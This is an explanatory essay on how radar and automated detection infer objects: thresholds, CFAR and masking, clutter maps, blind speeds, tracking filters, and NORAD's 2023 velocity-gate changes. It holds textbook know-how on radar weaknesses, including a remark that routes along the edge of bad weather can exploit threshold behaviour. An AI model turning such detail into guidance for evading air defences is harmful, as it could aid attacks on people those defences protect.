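# Sensors that infer objects: how radar and automated detection shape what military operators see

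## Sensors that relay a measurement and sensors that report an object

Military sensors pick up light, heat, sound or radio waves and tell people about things they could not otherwise perceive, or could not perceive soon enough. Armed forces use them to find out what is in the battlespace, which is the air, land, sea and space where an operation takes place and everything there that affects it. Some sensors give a person a picture or a sound, and the person works out what is there. Others run software that infers the presence of an aircraft, ship or vehicle and marks it on a screen. Much of what a warship's crew or an air-defence team knows about its surroundings comes from these inferred marks, and the crew may have only minutes to decide whether to fire.

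A ship's crew can detect the same aircraft with either kind of sensor. A lookout with binoculars sees a grey shape with two engines, low over the horizon in some haze. An operator at a radar console sees a small geometric figure with a short line pointing out of it and a number beside it. The lookout still has to recognise what the enlarged image shows, whereas software has already judged for the operator that a series of echoes comes from one flying object. If the operator's figure is wrong, the mistake happened before anyone looked at it. The operator isn't necessarily worse off, though, because the lookout could mistake a large bird for an aircraft and couldn't estimate an aircraft's speed as well as the radar does.

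The binoculars are an *extended human sensor*, a device that relays a measurement and leaves recognition to the person. The radar is an *object-inferencing sensor*, whose algorithms infer that an object is present and report the object instead of the measurement. The two types differ in whether a person or the device determines that an object exists. Both names are descriptive labels, not established terms in engineering or military doctrine.

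The difference between these two kinds of sensor matters most when no object appears. A lookout who sees nothing still knows roughly how thick the haze is and how long the search has lasted, while an operator with an empty screen knows only that the software reported no object. The antenna may have received an echo that the software rejected.

"Decide" is a loose word for what software does. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that machines cannot decide or choose anything and merely "execute processes". This correction is useful for radar because it points to the engineers who wrote the rule. They chose what would count as an object long before the echo arrived, and the operator inherits their choice. The word "sensor" is also open to objection. *Deep Sensing, the New Military AI* (2025), an article on the international-law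 blog Opinio Juris, argues that presenting machine-learning systems as natural "sensors" diverts attention in a way that looks strategic. The worry has some force, because people expect a sensor to measure and can mistake its inference for a measurement.

In a monograph on AI and military judgement, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI redistributes thinking across people, data, models, interfaces and institutions, and would assess all of these together instead of the device alone. That seems right, and it makes it more urgent to know which of them did which part of the thinking.

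### What a radar measures

A radar sends a short burst of radio waves in a known direction and receives whatever reflects back. Thurber, in *Advanced Signal Processing Techniques for the Detection of Surface Targets*, a 1983 article from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, describes a common type whose antenna turns through a full circle every 1 to 10 seconds. The direction of the antenna at the moment of the echo gives the bearing. The delay gives the range. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, c, and have to go out and come back, so an echo that arrives after a time t comes from a distance

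R = c × t / 2.

An echo that takes 200 microseconds has come from an object 30 kilometres away.

Speed comes from the Doppler effect. Waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent, and waves from a receding object return at a slightly lower one. The shift is

f_d = 2 × f_0 × v_r / c,

where f_0 is the transmitted frequency and v_r is the object's speed along the line between it and the radar. For a radar at 3 gigahertz and an aircraft closing at 200 metres per second, the shift is 4,000 hertz, or about one part in 750,000. If the same aircraft flies straight across the line of sight, the shift is zero. Doppler therefore gives only the part of the motion that points towards or away from the radar, and the system has to work out the true course from successive positions. Modern sets still start from these quantities: *A Tutorial on AI-Empowered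 Integrated Sensing and Communications* (2025) lists time delay, frequency shift and angle of arrival as the sources of a radar's information about an object.

Radar measurements do not amount to a picture. Thurber's example was a group of radars that watched a missile test range off California to make sure no boats were in the way before firing. They sent pulses of 0.1 microseconds in a beam 0.9 degrees wide. A pulse that short can separate objects about 15 metres apart in range. The radar is far less precise sideways. At 20 nautical miles the beam is nearly 600 metres across, so two boats side by side within that width can return a single echo.

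### The early screen and the move to automatic detection

Early radars showed these echoes to the operator almost unprocessed. The receiver converted the returning energy to a voltage, which set the brightness of a spot on a cathode ray tube. The spot's distance from the centre of the tube represented range, and its angle around the centre represented bearing. This display is *raw video*, the received signal shown before an algorithm has identified any objects in it. Thurber states that the person watching the display determined both whether a target was present and where it was.

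By the test above, an early radar is similar to binoculars, except that a bright spot looks nothing like an aircraft and the operator needed training to read it. Davis (1969), in *Radar Symbology Studies Leading to Standardization*, a report from the US Army's Human Engineering Laboratories, recalled that operators learned to recognise "target signatures" among the spots, which they called pips, and to separate them from the returns of clouds and terrain. Radar engineers use the term *clutter* for unwanted echoes from sources such as land, sea, weather and birds.

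Thurber thought an operator could distinguish a real contact from the receiver's own thermal noise relatively easily. Relying on an operator worked well with few targets and no interfering signals. Those conditions often don't hold at sea, where waves return echoes that can mask a boat. There is also too much data for a person to assess in full. A high-resolution surface radar of the kind Thurber described produces around 16,000 range values after each pulse, or nearly nine million a second at 550 pulses a second. A cathode ray tube blends these values into a glow that a person can watch, but nobody can assess each one consistently for hours. Thurber argued for automation because dense or cluttered surroundings require "reliable and repeatable" detection.

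Automatic detection uses a rule instead of a human observer. In the simplest version, the system declares a detection wherever the signal rises above a set level, the threshold. Each declared detection, with its position and time, is a *plot*. The system then links plots that it attributes to one object into a *track*, with an estimated position, speed and heading. The rule can produce a *false alarm*, which is a reported detection where no object of interest exists, or a *miss*, which is a real object that the system does not report. On Thurber's test range, a false alarm would delay a firing unnecessarily, while a miss could leave a fishing boat in danger from a missile.

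Davis described the same change from the operator's point of view. At first the screen showed only pips. Later, computers could draw a geometric form around a pip to identify the target. Davis expected future displays to use synthetic video, which a computer generates from its analysis of the returns, and to show "clear symbols on an uncluttered ground". When the screen showed both form and pip, an operator who doubted the form could look at the pip inside it and see whether it was strong and steady or smeared like rain. Davis had good reasons to want the clutter gone, and operators who have to search through it also make mistakes, but an uncluttered display removes that check unless the system can bring back the raw video on request.

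The two kinds of radar existed side by side for decades. In 1983 Thurber wrote that automatic systems for air defence and air traffic control performed "almost flawlessly", though at great expense, while many other radars, including those that help ships avoid collisions, still relied solely on a display and an operator. Thurber gave no figures for this performance, so the claim is best read as an engineer's general impression. Both groups of radars used the same physics, so the two kinds of sensor differ in the processing after the antenna, not in the type of wave.

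### Thermal sights, drone video and sonar

Every device alters the measurement it relays. Night-vision goggles amplify faint light many times over, along with noise. A thermal sight measures infrared radiation and assigns a shade of grey to each level. If its automatic contrast control stretches the scale to fit a burning vehicle, a person standing nearby may blend into the background. A drone that sends video over a narrow radio link compresses it first, which discards fine detail, possibly including the detail that would distinguish a rifle from a shovel. All three still count as extended human sensors because, although their processing changes how easily a person can see something, the person still has to judge that something is there.

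Sensors that relay a measurement still require expertise from the person using them. Dubois, Coler and Wörtche (2014), in *Knowledge, sensory experience, and sensor technology*, grant that sensors overcome limits of human perception but point out that "raw" sensor data need interpretation, which draws on several kinds of knowledge. Someone who has never used a thermal sight can look at a warm engine through one and not recognize it.

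Thurber's own processor shows how gradual the change from relaying measurements to reporting objects can be. Its first stage stored the returns from four successive pulses and combined them with different weights, which worked like turning up the contrast and made slow or stationary boats stand out from the sea by up to a factor of three. It also compared the four values from each spot. If the largest was much greater than the next largest, the processor treated it as interference from another transmitter and ignored it. That rule already assumes that a real boat does not appear for one pulse and vanish. Only the next stage compared the result with a threshold and declared a target. The two kinds of sensor therefore differ in degree, but the threshold is an important step, because a weak echo that would otherwise appear dim is either reported or left out, and the operator can't examine an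 echo that has been left out.

Drone video may or may not include inferred objects. With a plain video feed, the analyst has to recognize the objects. If software marks the vehicles in the picture, those marks are the output of an object-inferencing sensor, though the video itself is not. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) says that human analysts have traditionally processed such feeds, and gives the example of MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that uses computer-vision models to detect and track objects in data from many sensors.

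Access to the underlying image makes a large difference to whether a person can catch the software's errors. Wood and Rebera imagine security services whose software flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and stops the error. The example assumes that the reviewer has usable footage, enough time and the willingness to overrule the software. Radar operators often have less to check, because even raw radar video doesn't show what an aircraft is carrying.

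Sonar has the same range of forms as radar. In passive sonar, underwater microphones pick up the noise of a vessel's machinery and propeller. An operator who listens through headphones and recognises a ship by its rhythm is using an extended human sensor. *Robust Filtering* (2025) describes the other form, in which an algorithm infers the target's bearing or range from the signals of a microphone array. It treats the presence and position of a target as things to infer from a signal in both radar and sonar, as engineers ordinarily do.

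### Older statements of the idea

Sonar also produced one early attempt to automate the whole process of turning measurements into reported objects. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1982) describes HASP/SIAP, a program that interpreted sounds from microphone arrays in the ocean. It inferred families of related tones from lines in the sound's frequency spectrum, then engines and propellers from the tones, then particular kinds of vessel from the engines and propellers. At each stage the program applied rules that its builders had drawn from human analysts, and it could also use other information, such as reports of shipping. Comparing such a program with human analysts is an obvious but imperfect way to judge it. If the program reports a ship that the analysts did not, the extra contact may be a false alarm or a ship that they missed, and the comparison alone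 is not enough to tell which.

A more formal version came from the engineering of industrial controls. Benoit and Foulloy (1991), in *Symbolic sensors*, proposed a sensor that would output words about its measurement instead of only a number. They took a set of possible measurements, E, and a set of symbols, L. Each symbol corresponds to some subset of E, which they called its translation, τ. The sensor's interpretation, ι, runs the other way:

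ι(x) = L₁ if x lies in τ(L₁).

In a workshop paper from earlier the same year, Benoit and Foulloy (1991) built such a thermometer. They defined "good" as 18 to 22 °C, and the thermometer derived "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot" from that range. It first classified 25 °C as "warm". A human teacher instructed it three times to lower its interpretation, and each time it moved one degree from the bottom of "warm" to "good". On the fourth cycle it classified 25 °C as "good".

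A sensor that reports symbols gives the same symbol for several measurements, so a reader who sees "warm" cannot recover the temperature. Somebody also chose the boundaries between symbols to suit a task. Benoit and Foulloy note that a distance of 10 centimetres between a robot's tool and a workpiece might be "long" for inserting a part and "short" for painting it.

Radar detection fits their scheme, with signal strength as the measurement and "object" and "no object" as the symbols, but a radar's symbol can be false in a way that "warm" can hardly be. The temperature is there whatever word the sensor gives it, and moving the boundary of "warm" changes how useful the word is. "Object" refers to something beyond the measurement that may or may not exist.

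Engineers have good reasons to want a sensor to report objects rather than the raw signal. *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy* (Husain and Porter, 2017), a design proposal for unmanned combat aircraft, suggests replacing the raw radar signal with a record of each detected object's position, speed, heading, type and classification. The last two are judgements about what kind of thing the object is. With a common format, a builder can fit a better radar without rewriting the software that uses its output. A ship that combines several radars under one display benefits in the same way. The drawback is that a person or program reading the record cannot tell a strong, clean echo from one that barely passed the detection threshold, unless the designers added a field for it.

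### From signal to decision

The full chain for the aircraft on the ship's screen is signal, detection, track, identity, symbol and decision. The antenna receives a signal, software declares detections in it, and more software joins the detections into a track. Software or a person then gives the track an identity, which is an allegiance such as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, with intermediate grades. The display draws a standard symbol that encodes the identity, the kind of object and its motion. A person looks at the symbol and decides what to do. Each step works on the output of the one before and usually passes on less than it received, so the chain can mislead even when most of its steps are right. For example, the screen may show a real aircraft in the correct position but with a symbol for the wrong allegiance.

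## How a radar decides that something is there

Detection software checks the radar's surroundings one small cell at a time. Each cell covers a short span of range at one bearing, and the receiver supplies a power reading for it. The software tests whether that reading is better explained by noise alone or by noise plus an echo. The test does not distinguish between sources of the echo, so an airliner, a gull and a weather balloon all count as "noise plus echo".

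The test can't be perfect, because both noise and echoes vary. The receiver's thermal noise is weak on average but occasionally peaks as high as a real echo, and a real echo sometimes fades into the noise. Any threshold therefore produces some false alarms, when noise exceeds it, and some misses, when an echo falls below it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

### What a lower threshold costs

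Engineers usually start from the false alarms. They fix a rate that users can live with and then look for the rule that catches the most real objects at that rate. TU Berlin's *Detection Theory for Radar*, a chapter of course notes, gives the rule for a single cell. If the noise has an average power of σ² and the threshold is γ, noise alone exceeds the threshold with probability

Pfa = e^(−γ/σ²).

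Pfa is the probability of a false alarm in one cell on one look. The threshold has to be 13.8 times the average noise power to hold Pfa at one in a million, and 9.2 times to hold it at one in ten thousand.

The probability of catching a real object depends on how its echo behaves. An aircraft reflects from many surfaces at once, and these reflections reinforce or cancel each other as it turns by even a small angle, so its echo fluctuates. Swerling (1954), in *Probability of Detection for Fluctuating Targets*, worked out detection probabilities for several kinds of fluctuation, and radar engineers still use these models. For the commonest one, with a single pulse, the result is

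Pd = Pfa^(1/(1+SNR)).

Pd is the probability that the radar detects an object that is in the cell. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the average power of the echo divided by the average power of the noise. The formula follows from the one for noise because, in this model, the combined power of echo and noise varies in the same way as the power of noise alone. Its average is 1 + SNR times as high, so it is more likely to exceed the same threshold.

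Suppose a radar has 2,000 range cells at each of 360 bearings, or 720,000 cells per scan, and an aircraft has an SNR of 20.

| Pfa per cell | Threshold (times average noise) | False alarms per scan | Pd at SNR 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 18.4 | 0.007 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 1 million | 13.8 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 72 | 0.65 |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom row raises the chance of detecting the aircraft by 13 percentage points and multiplies the false alarms by a hundred. If the antenna turns once every ten seconds, 72 false alarms a scan come to about 26,000 an hour, more than any operator could investigate. Most systems combine detections over time, which makes this trade-off much less severe than it is for a single pulse.

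Echo strength affects detection more than the threshold does. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, so the same aircraft has an SNR of 320 at half the range and 1.25 at twice the range. With Pfa at one in a million, the chance of detection is 96 percent at half the range and about 0.2 percent at twice the range. Lowering the threshold to the bottom row of the table raises the chance at twice the range only to 1.7 percent. An empty patch of screen close to the ship is therefore fairly good evidence that nothing of that size is there, but a patch far out that looks just as empty is almost no evidence.

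### A threshold that follows the noise

The calculation so far assumes that the average noise is known and is the same everywhere, which isn't true at sea. *Search Radar Automation* (Emch and Kirkland, 1992), a history from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, describes an early attempt to connect a radar to a computer aboard the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany. The equipment used one fixed threshold, and enough echoes from waves, weather and land exceeded it to flood the computer with false targets.

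In 1965 Alexander Kossiakoff, then the laboratory's associate director, proposed suppressing the parts of the signal where clutter was strong enough to hide an aircraft anyway. He and James Austin devised circuits that compared each reading with a few readings at slightly shorter and longer ranges. Engineers call the general method *constant false alarm rate* detection, or CFAR. Its basic version is called cell averaging.

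1. The processor takes the reading from one cell, the cell under test.
2. It skips a few guard cells on either side, because a strong echo spills into them.
3. It averages the readings in N reference cells beyond the guard cells. This average is its estimate of the local noise.
4. It multiplies the average by N(Pfa^(−1/N) − 1) to get the threshold.
5. It declares a detection if the cell under test is above the threshold, and then moves one cell along and starts again.

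With 16 reference cells and a Pfa of one in a million, the multiplier is about 21.9. If the average noise were known exactly, 13.8 would be enough. The difference is a safety margin, because an average of only 16 readings will sometimes come out too low by chance. *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors* (Weinberg, 2017) gives a formula for how many detections are lost to this margin. For the aircraft with an SNR of 20, Pd falls from 0.52 to 0.36. Doubling the reference cells to 32 lowers the multiplier to 17.3 and raises Pd to 0.44. More cells would help further, but a longer window is also more likely to include a coastline, a rain shower or another aircraft.

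Engineers still use this rule. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) applies it to simulated radar data with 56 reference cells. With that many cells, the multiplier for a false-alarm probability of one in a million would be about 15.7.

The false-alarm rate stays constant only if the reference cells resemble the cell under test and the noise varies in the way the formula assumes. Weinberg, of Australia's defence science agency, explains that early radars met the second condition reasonably well because each cell covered a large patch of sea, and the echoes of many waves blended into something like thermal noise. Modern radars have smaller cells, in which the sea produces occasional strong spikes that can greatly increase false alarms. One of the long-tailed models Weinberg discusses for such clutter is the Pareto distribution. If its shape parameter is 5, a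 threshold at 13.8 times the average gives a false alarm in about 6 cells out of 10,000, where the thermal-noise model predicts one in a million. Weinberg describes newer detectors that keep the rate constant in some kinds of long-tailed clutter, but not yet in all.

*Terrier/Tartar* (Bath, 1981) describes SYS-1, a US Navy system that grew out of Kossiakoff's idea and examined about a million cells a second. In theory, its adaptive thresholds would let through a few false detections per turn of the antenna, but in trials at sea its three-dimensional radars, which measure height as well as range and bearing, produced many in severe clutter and interference. Bath doubted that better thresholds alone could ever make a single turn of the antenna conclusive, and warned that false tracks would eventually "destroy the user's confidence in the system".

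### How one echo hides another

The reference cells are supposed to contain only noise. If another aircraft is in one of them, its echo enters the average and raises the threshold for neighbouring cells, an effect engineers call *masking*.

Suppose that 15 of the 16 reference cells read 1, the average noise level, and that the last reads 200 because it contains a large aircraft. The average of the 16 cells is then 215/16, or 13.4, which raises the threshold from 21.9 to about 295 times the noise level. A smaller aircraft nearby with an echo of 40 would have exceeded the original threshold but is far below the new one, so the radar reports only the large aircraft.

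Two aircraft with equally strong echoes can hide each other. With these settings, the threshold always exceeds 1.37 times the reading in any single reference cell, so if each echo lies in the other's window, both fall below the threshold and the radar reports neither, however strong they are. Using 32 reference cells lowers the factor to 0.54, which solves this particular case. But the designer chooses the number of cells, and an operator cannot tell from the screen what that number is.

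Other rules work better when a second target is nearby. *Ordered-statistic* CFAR sorts the reference readings by size and uses one of them, for example the twelfth of 16, in place of the average. A single enormous echo takes the top rank and hardly changes the twelfth reading. Weinberg compared the two rules in simulations with a million runs for each target strength and an interfering target up to 1,000 times as strong as the background. Cell averaging did better when there was no second target, but it deteriorated badly next to a strong one, where an ordered-statistic detector lost less. A designer who expects aircraft in formation would probably accept slightly worse detection of lone targets, but the choice is less obvious for a radar that watches an empty stretch of ocean.

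Edges in the clutter cause a related problem, and the error depends on which side of the edge the cell is on. *Introduction to Radar Systems* (O'Donnell, 2002), a lecture from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, illustrates this with a rain cloud a few miles from the radar. Suppose the rain returns ten times as much power as the noise. For a cell just inside the shower, half of the reference cells are in rain and half are in clear air, so the average is too low for the rain. With 16 reference cells and a design false-alarm rate of one in a million, the true probability of a false alarm there is about 3.6 in 10,000, some 360 times the design rate. For the last clear cell outside the shower, the same average is too high. The threshold is about 121 times the noise, so the radar again misses the aircraft with an echo of 40.

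A common remedy is to average the two sides separately and use the larger result. O'Donnell notes that this reduces false alarms at sharp boundaries but that nearby targets still suppress detection. Using the larger average also raises the threshold further for an aircraft just outside the rain. A pilot or missile designer who knows this has a reason to plan a route along the edge of bad weather.

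### Clutter maps and speed filters

Some clutter, such as a hill or a tower, stays in one place. A radar can store a *clutter map*, which records the usual echo strength of each cell over many scans, and compare each new reading with that cell's history. This avoids the problem of edges, because the comparison no longer uses neighbouring cells. But the echo of an object that stays still gradually becomes part of the average it is compared with. Suppose each scan contributes 1 percent to the stored average and the threshold is 15 times that average. If a boat with an echo 40 times the noise drops anchor in a cell that previously held only noise, it passes the threshold for five scans and vanishes on the sixth, so at ten seconds a scan the operator sees it for less than a minute.

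Speed filters use the Doppler effect instead. The simplest kind subtracts each pulse's echo from the one before. A hill returns the same signal both times, so the difference is zero, while the echo of a moving object changes between pulses and leaves a remainder. USAFA's *Doppler & MTI*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, covers a well-known flaw in this method, which is that some moving objects cancel too. If an object moves exactly half a wavelength between pulses, the round trip changes by a full wavelength and the echo looks unchanged. These *blind speeds* are

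v = n × λ × f_p / 2,

where λ is the wavelength, f_p is the number of pulses per second and n is any whole number. A radar with a 10-centimetre wavelength and 1,000 pulses a second is blind at 50 metres per second and at every multiple of 50. An aircraft closing at 200 metres per second would be invisible to it. Designers avoid this by varying the pulse rate, which moves the blind speeds around.

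Designers can't get around zero speed in the same way, because rejecting it is the purpose of the filter. While an aircraft flies across the line of sight, it has no speed towards the radar, so the filter removes it as it would a hill. Some clutter always gets through. The causes Bath lists are small instabilities in the transmitter, the motion of the clutter relative to the antenna and the limits of the receiver. A designer can remove more clutter by widening the band of rejected speeds, but the filter then also removes slow-flying objects.

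The operator never sees what a map, a filter or a threshold removes, unless the console can also show raw video. Most search radars of the early 1960s also had at least half a dozen circuits for reducing clutter, according to Emch and Kirkland, and using the wrong one for the conditions made targets harder to detect. But the operator switched these circuits on and off by hand and could see what changed on the screen.

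Operators did not necessarily see more when they watched raw radar video. In the 1960s a team from the Johns Hopkins laboratory recorded raw video aboard the USS Mahan in the Gulf of Tonkin and compared it with what the ship's operators had tracked. In slow-motion replays, the team found many clear aircraft paths that the operators had missed or confused, often near clutter. An experimental automatic system found most of these paths in the same recordings. Emch and Kirkland were reporting on their own laboratory's invention, and a replay without time pressure is a demanding standard for a sailor on watch. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue for going back to raw video alone. Raw video does have the advantage that someone else can notice an echo a tired operator overlooks, whereas an echo rejected by a filter never reaches the screen.

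### The balloon and the three objects of February 2023

In late January and early February 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon with a payload about the size of three school buses crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, watches for such intrusions. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, admitted to reporters soon afterwards that NORAD had failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons and that the intelligence agencies had found them instead. He called this a "domain awareness gap", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

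NORAD then changed its radar settings, and within days it found more objects. According to the Pentagon, ground radar detected one on 9 February, and a fighter shot it down off the northern coast of Alaska the next day. US aircraft shot down a second over Canada's Yukon on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February.

VanHerck explained the change that evening in a briefing transcribed in Erickson (2023), *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*. He said that radars "essentially filter out information based on speed", using settings called velocity gates to remove slow clutter. A radar that reported everything from zero speed "up to, say, 100" would show far more. NORAD had adjusted some of these gates to see smaller objects better. VanHerck gave no unit for the 100 and did not say whether the gates acted on the Doppler shift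 or on speeds that software calculated later. Either way, the old settings treated an object drifting with the wind as clutter, so the operator would not see it.

John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, gave a matching account the next day in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He said that NORAD had modified "the filters and the gains" to look for small, slow objects at high altitude, and that anyone who sets a radar to look for a certain thing is more likely to find it. Lieutenant-General Pelletier, a Canadian officer at NORAD, told Canada's parliament in testimony on openparliament.ca that lowering the filter risks more false contacts, from birds or possibly even dust in the wind, and that the change had probably made the later detections possible.

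A reporter asked VanHerck why NORAD had waited. The administration had briefed Congress on the Chinese balloon programme the previous August, so someone in government already knew that slow objects mattered. VanHerck answered that NORAD had seen no need to change the settings until the balloon's slow speed drew attention. Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defence who shared the briefing, added that intelligence analysts had pieced together much of what they knew about earlier balloons only afterwards. The gates made sense for radars meant to catch bombers and cruise missiles, but they rested on a judgement about which objects were worth reporting, and nobody revisited that judgement until after the balloon had crossed the continent.

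The Lake Huron object shows how weak a contact can be even after it passes the filters. NORAD detected it at 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on 11 February, about 70 miles north of the US border. It crossed into the United States at 6 p.m., and F-15 fighters arrived an hour later, close to nightfall and without a data link to the ground radar. They found nothing. The radar operators then lost the track, and the civil aviation authority had never had one, so NORAD called the contact an anomaly. Several hours later, an intermittent contact appeared further east, near Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was likely the same object but could not confirm it.

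Fighters intercepted this contact the next day. The pilots used heat-seeking missiles because, VanHerck said, it was very hard to keep a radar track on something so small and a radar-guided missile was less likely to hit. The first missile missed and landed in the water, as Copp (2023) reported in *1st missile strike at aerial object over Lake Huron missed, Milley says*, but the second hit the object.

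Kirby said that none of the three objects had threatened people on the ground, sent any detectable signals, carried a crew or shown any sign of propulsion. The military destroyed them, he said, because they floated at about 20,000 and 40,000 feet, near the altitudes of airliners, and because nobody could rule out that they were spying. On 16 February, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response* (2023), Biden said that the objects were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. He also said that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in objects in the sky, and that more were now visible partly because of the radar changes. Task & Purpose, citing an Aviation Week report, said that one of the three may have been a hobby balloon from the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, a balloon club.

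The official explanation is convincing but incomplete, because it doesn't isolate the effect of the filters. VanHerck acknowledged that NORAD's staff were also on heightened alert, and they may have pursued contacts that they would have let pass in January. None of these statements gives the number of extra contacts that the new settings produced, or how many turned out to be birds, so the drawbacks of the change can't be measured from them.

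It is also unclear whether the radars made any mistake in these three cases, because something was there each time. If a false alarm is a detection where no object of interest exists, a hobby balloon is a false alarm for an officer looking for spy balloons but a correct detection for one who keeps airliners clear of obstacles. Before February, the filters were set to treat all such objects as uninteresting, which decided the question in advance.

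### Birds and small drones

VanHerck said that over the years NORAD had sent fighters after radar tracks that the pilots could not match to anything, and that it had attributed some of these to birds and some to weather but could not explain others.

Small drones make the problem harder because their radar measurements are similar to those of birds. A small quadcopter and a large gull each fly at perhaps 10 to 20 metres per second and have a reflecting area of about 0.01 square metres. A velocity gate therefore can't remove the gulls without also removing the quadcopter. The drone's weak echo also shortens the warning time. If a radar detects an aircraft with a reflecting area of 10 square metres at 200 kilometres, it gets the same SNR from the drone only at about 36 kilometres, provided hills and the curve of the earth don't hide it.

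The false-alarm formulas don't account for birds, because Pfa covers only noise that exceeds the threshold. A gull returns a real echo, so "noise plus echo" is the correct test result even though the operator has no use for it. If 500 gulls and one drone are in view, each with a Pd of 0.65, a scan yields about 325 gull detections and detects the drone about two times out of three. Raising the threshold reduces both in the same proportion. Some airport radars add a threshold that rises over a whole area when a flock fills it with echoes. This keeps the screen usable for controllers guiding airliners but could also hide a drone flying among the birds.

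More detailed measurements can help a radar distinguish a drone from a bird. A quadcopter's spinning blades add a rapid flicker to its Doppler shift, which is absent when a bird glides. But the blades usually reflect much less power than the body, so a radar may detect the drone well before it can pick out the flicker.

Another approach sorts the detections after the threshold. *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Target Surveillance With Radar Sensors* (2021) describes tests of this approach on snow, which can clutter an airport radar badly. The processing removed known ground echoes with a clutter map, applied CFAR, extracted plots and then passed them to a small neural network. The network used features of each plot's shape that expert operators use to tell snow from aircraft by eye. Given pairs of plots from consecutive scans, the best version correctly recognised 98.6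 percent of the clutter and 98.8 percent of the targets. Snow is probably easier to tell from an aircraft than a gull is, because a gull is a single compact object that moves under its own power. The researchers tested the network on held-out parts of the same data, so the figures don't show how well it would work with another radar or in another winter. The network also couldn't recover any aircraft that the clutter map or CFAR had already removed.

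## How detections become tracks

A single plot has no speed or heading, and it may be noise. Before a radar can report an aircraft, a person or a program must work out which plots on successive turns of the antenna came from the same object. According to Bath, confirming a target with a single radar usually took three or four detections along a path that a real target could follow. Operators on warships used to match the plots by eye, and their difficulties explain much of what tracking software does.

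### Tracking by hand

On US warships after the Second World War, the senior radar operator adjusted the controls and searched the screen for new targets. An assistant then took over each target and followed its blip on every turn of the antenna until it disappeared. According to Emch and Kirkland, tests in the 1960s showed that one operator could accurately track at most six aircraft in clear conditions with the antenna turning once every eight to ten seconds, which left less than two seconds per aircraft. Clutter or interference reduced the number drastically. More operators could follow more aircraft, but the Navy was under pressure to cut crews and wanted even small ships to track large numbers of targets.

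The Navy automated prediction first. Once an operator had marked an aircraft, "rate-aided" circuits calculated its motion and moved a cursor to where it should appear next. The operator still had to judge whether the blip near the cursor was the same aircraft. Recordings from the USS Mahan showed that operators with this aid were not following every target of interest, although most officers in charge of ships' combat information centres believed they were. The operators became confused when two aircraft crossed or an echo faded, and software has trouble with the same two situations.

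### Predicting and correcting

Tracking software stores an estimated position and velocity for each object. Suppose it estimates that an aircraft is 50,000 metres away and approaching at 200 metres per second, and the antenna rotates once every 10 seconds. The next echo should come from 50,000 − 200 × 10 = 48,000 metres.

The tracker then draws a *gate*, a region around the predicted position, and considers only the plots inside it. The gate's width depends on how wrong the prediction and the measurement are likely to be. If their typical errors are 100 and 122 metres, the typical difference between them is √(100² + 122²), or about 158 metres. A gate that extends three times that distance either way, about 475 metres, catches about 997 of every 1,000 plots from the aircraft, as long as it flies straight and the errors follow a bell curve. Trackers also gate on bearing, and on height if the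 radar measures it.

Now a plot arrives at 48,300 metres, inside the gate. The tracker combines it with the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measured position − predicted position).

The gain is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the measurement moves the estimate. With a gain of 0.4, the new range is 48,000 + 0.4 × 300 = 48,120 metres. The tracker corrects the speed in the same way. The measurement put the aircraft 300 metres further out than expected after 10 seconds, a discrepancy of 30 metres per second. A speed gain of 0.1 lowers the closing speed from 200 to 197 metres per second.

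Many trackers calculate the gain with a method called the Kalman filter. In this one-dimensional case,

gain = P / (P + R),

where P is the square of the prediction's typical error and R is the square of the measurement's. Here that gives 10,000 / (10,000 + 14,900), or 0.4. The symbol on the screen therefore appears at 48,120 metres, a range that the radar did not measure. It is still the better estimate, with a typical error of about 77 metres against 122 for the plot alone.

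That advantage depends on the aircraft flying straight. After a long straight run, P becomes small, so the gain falls and the gate narrows. If the aircraft then turns, the estimate lags behind it, and the next plot may land outside the gate. Designers deal with this by adding some uncertainty to every prediction, or by running several filters that assume different kinds of motion and blending the results. Both remedies have drawbacks, because a wider gate lets in more stray plots and a higher gain makes the displayed heading jump about.

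### Matching plots to aircraft

Two aircraft close together can have overlapping gates. Suppose the tracker predicts aircraft A at 48,000 metres and aircraft B at 48,500 on the same bearing, and plots arrive at 48,300 and 48,900. A simple rule that makes the closest match first assigns the plot at 48,300 to B. The other plot is 900 metres from A's prediction, outside its gate, so A's track is not updated and the leftover plot starts a new track. The operator may soon see three symbols for two aircraft. A rule that considers both tracks together would assign the plot at 48,300 to A and the one at 48,900 to B, leaving no plot unmatched.

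The computation needed to consider all plots and tracks together grows quickly. Ten plots can be paired with ten tracks in about 3.6 million ways on a single scan, and each further scan multiplies the possibilities. Algorithms can find the best pairing for one scan without listing them all, but the best grouping over many scans remains hard to compute. Bath's system, SYS-1, instead used a quicker method that assigned plots to tracks scan by scan. A later approach, multiple hypothesis tracking, keeps several groupings in memory until further plots make one of them more likely. It typically reports only the most likely grouping, so an operator can't tell whether that grouping is nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the next.

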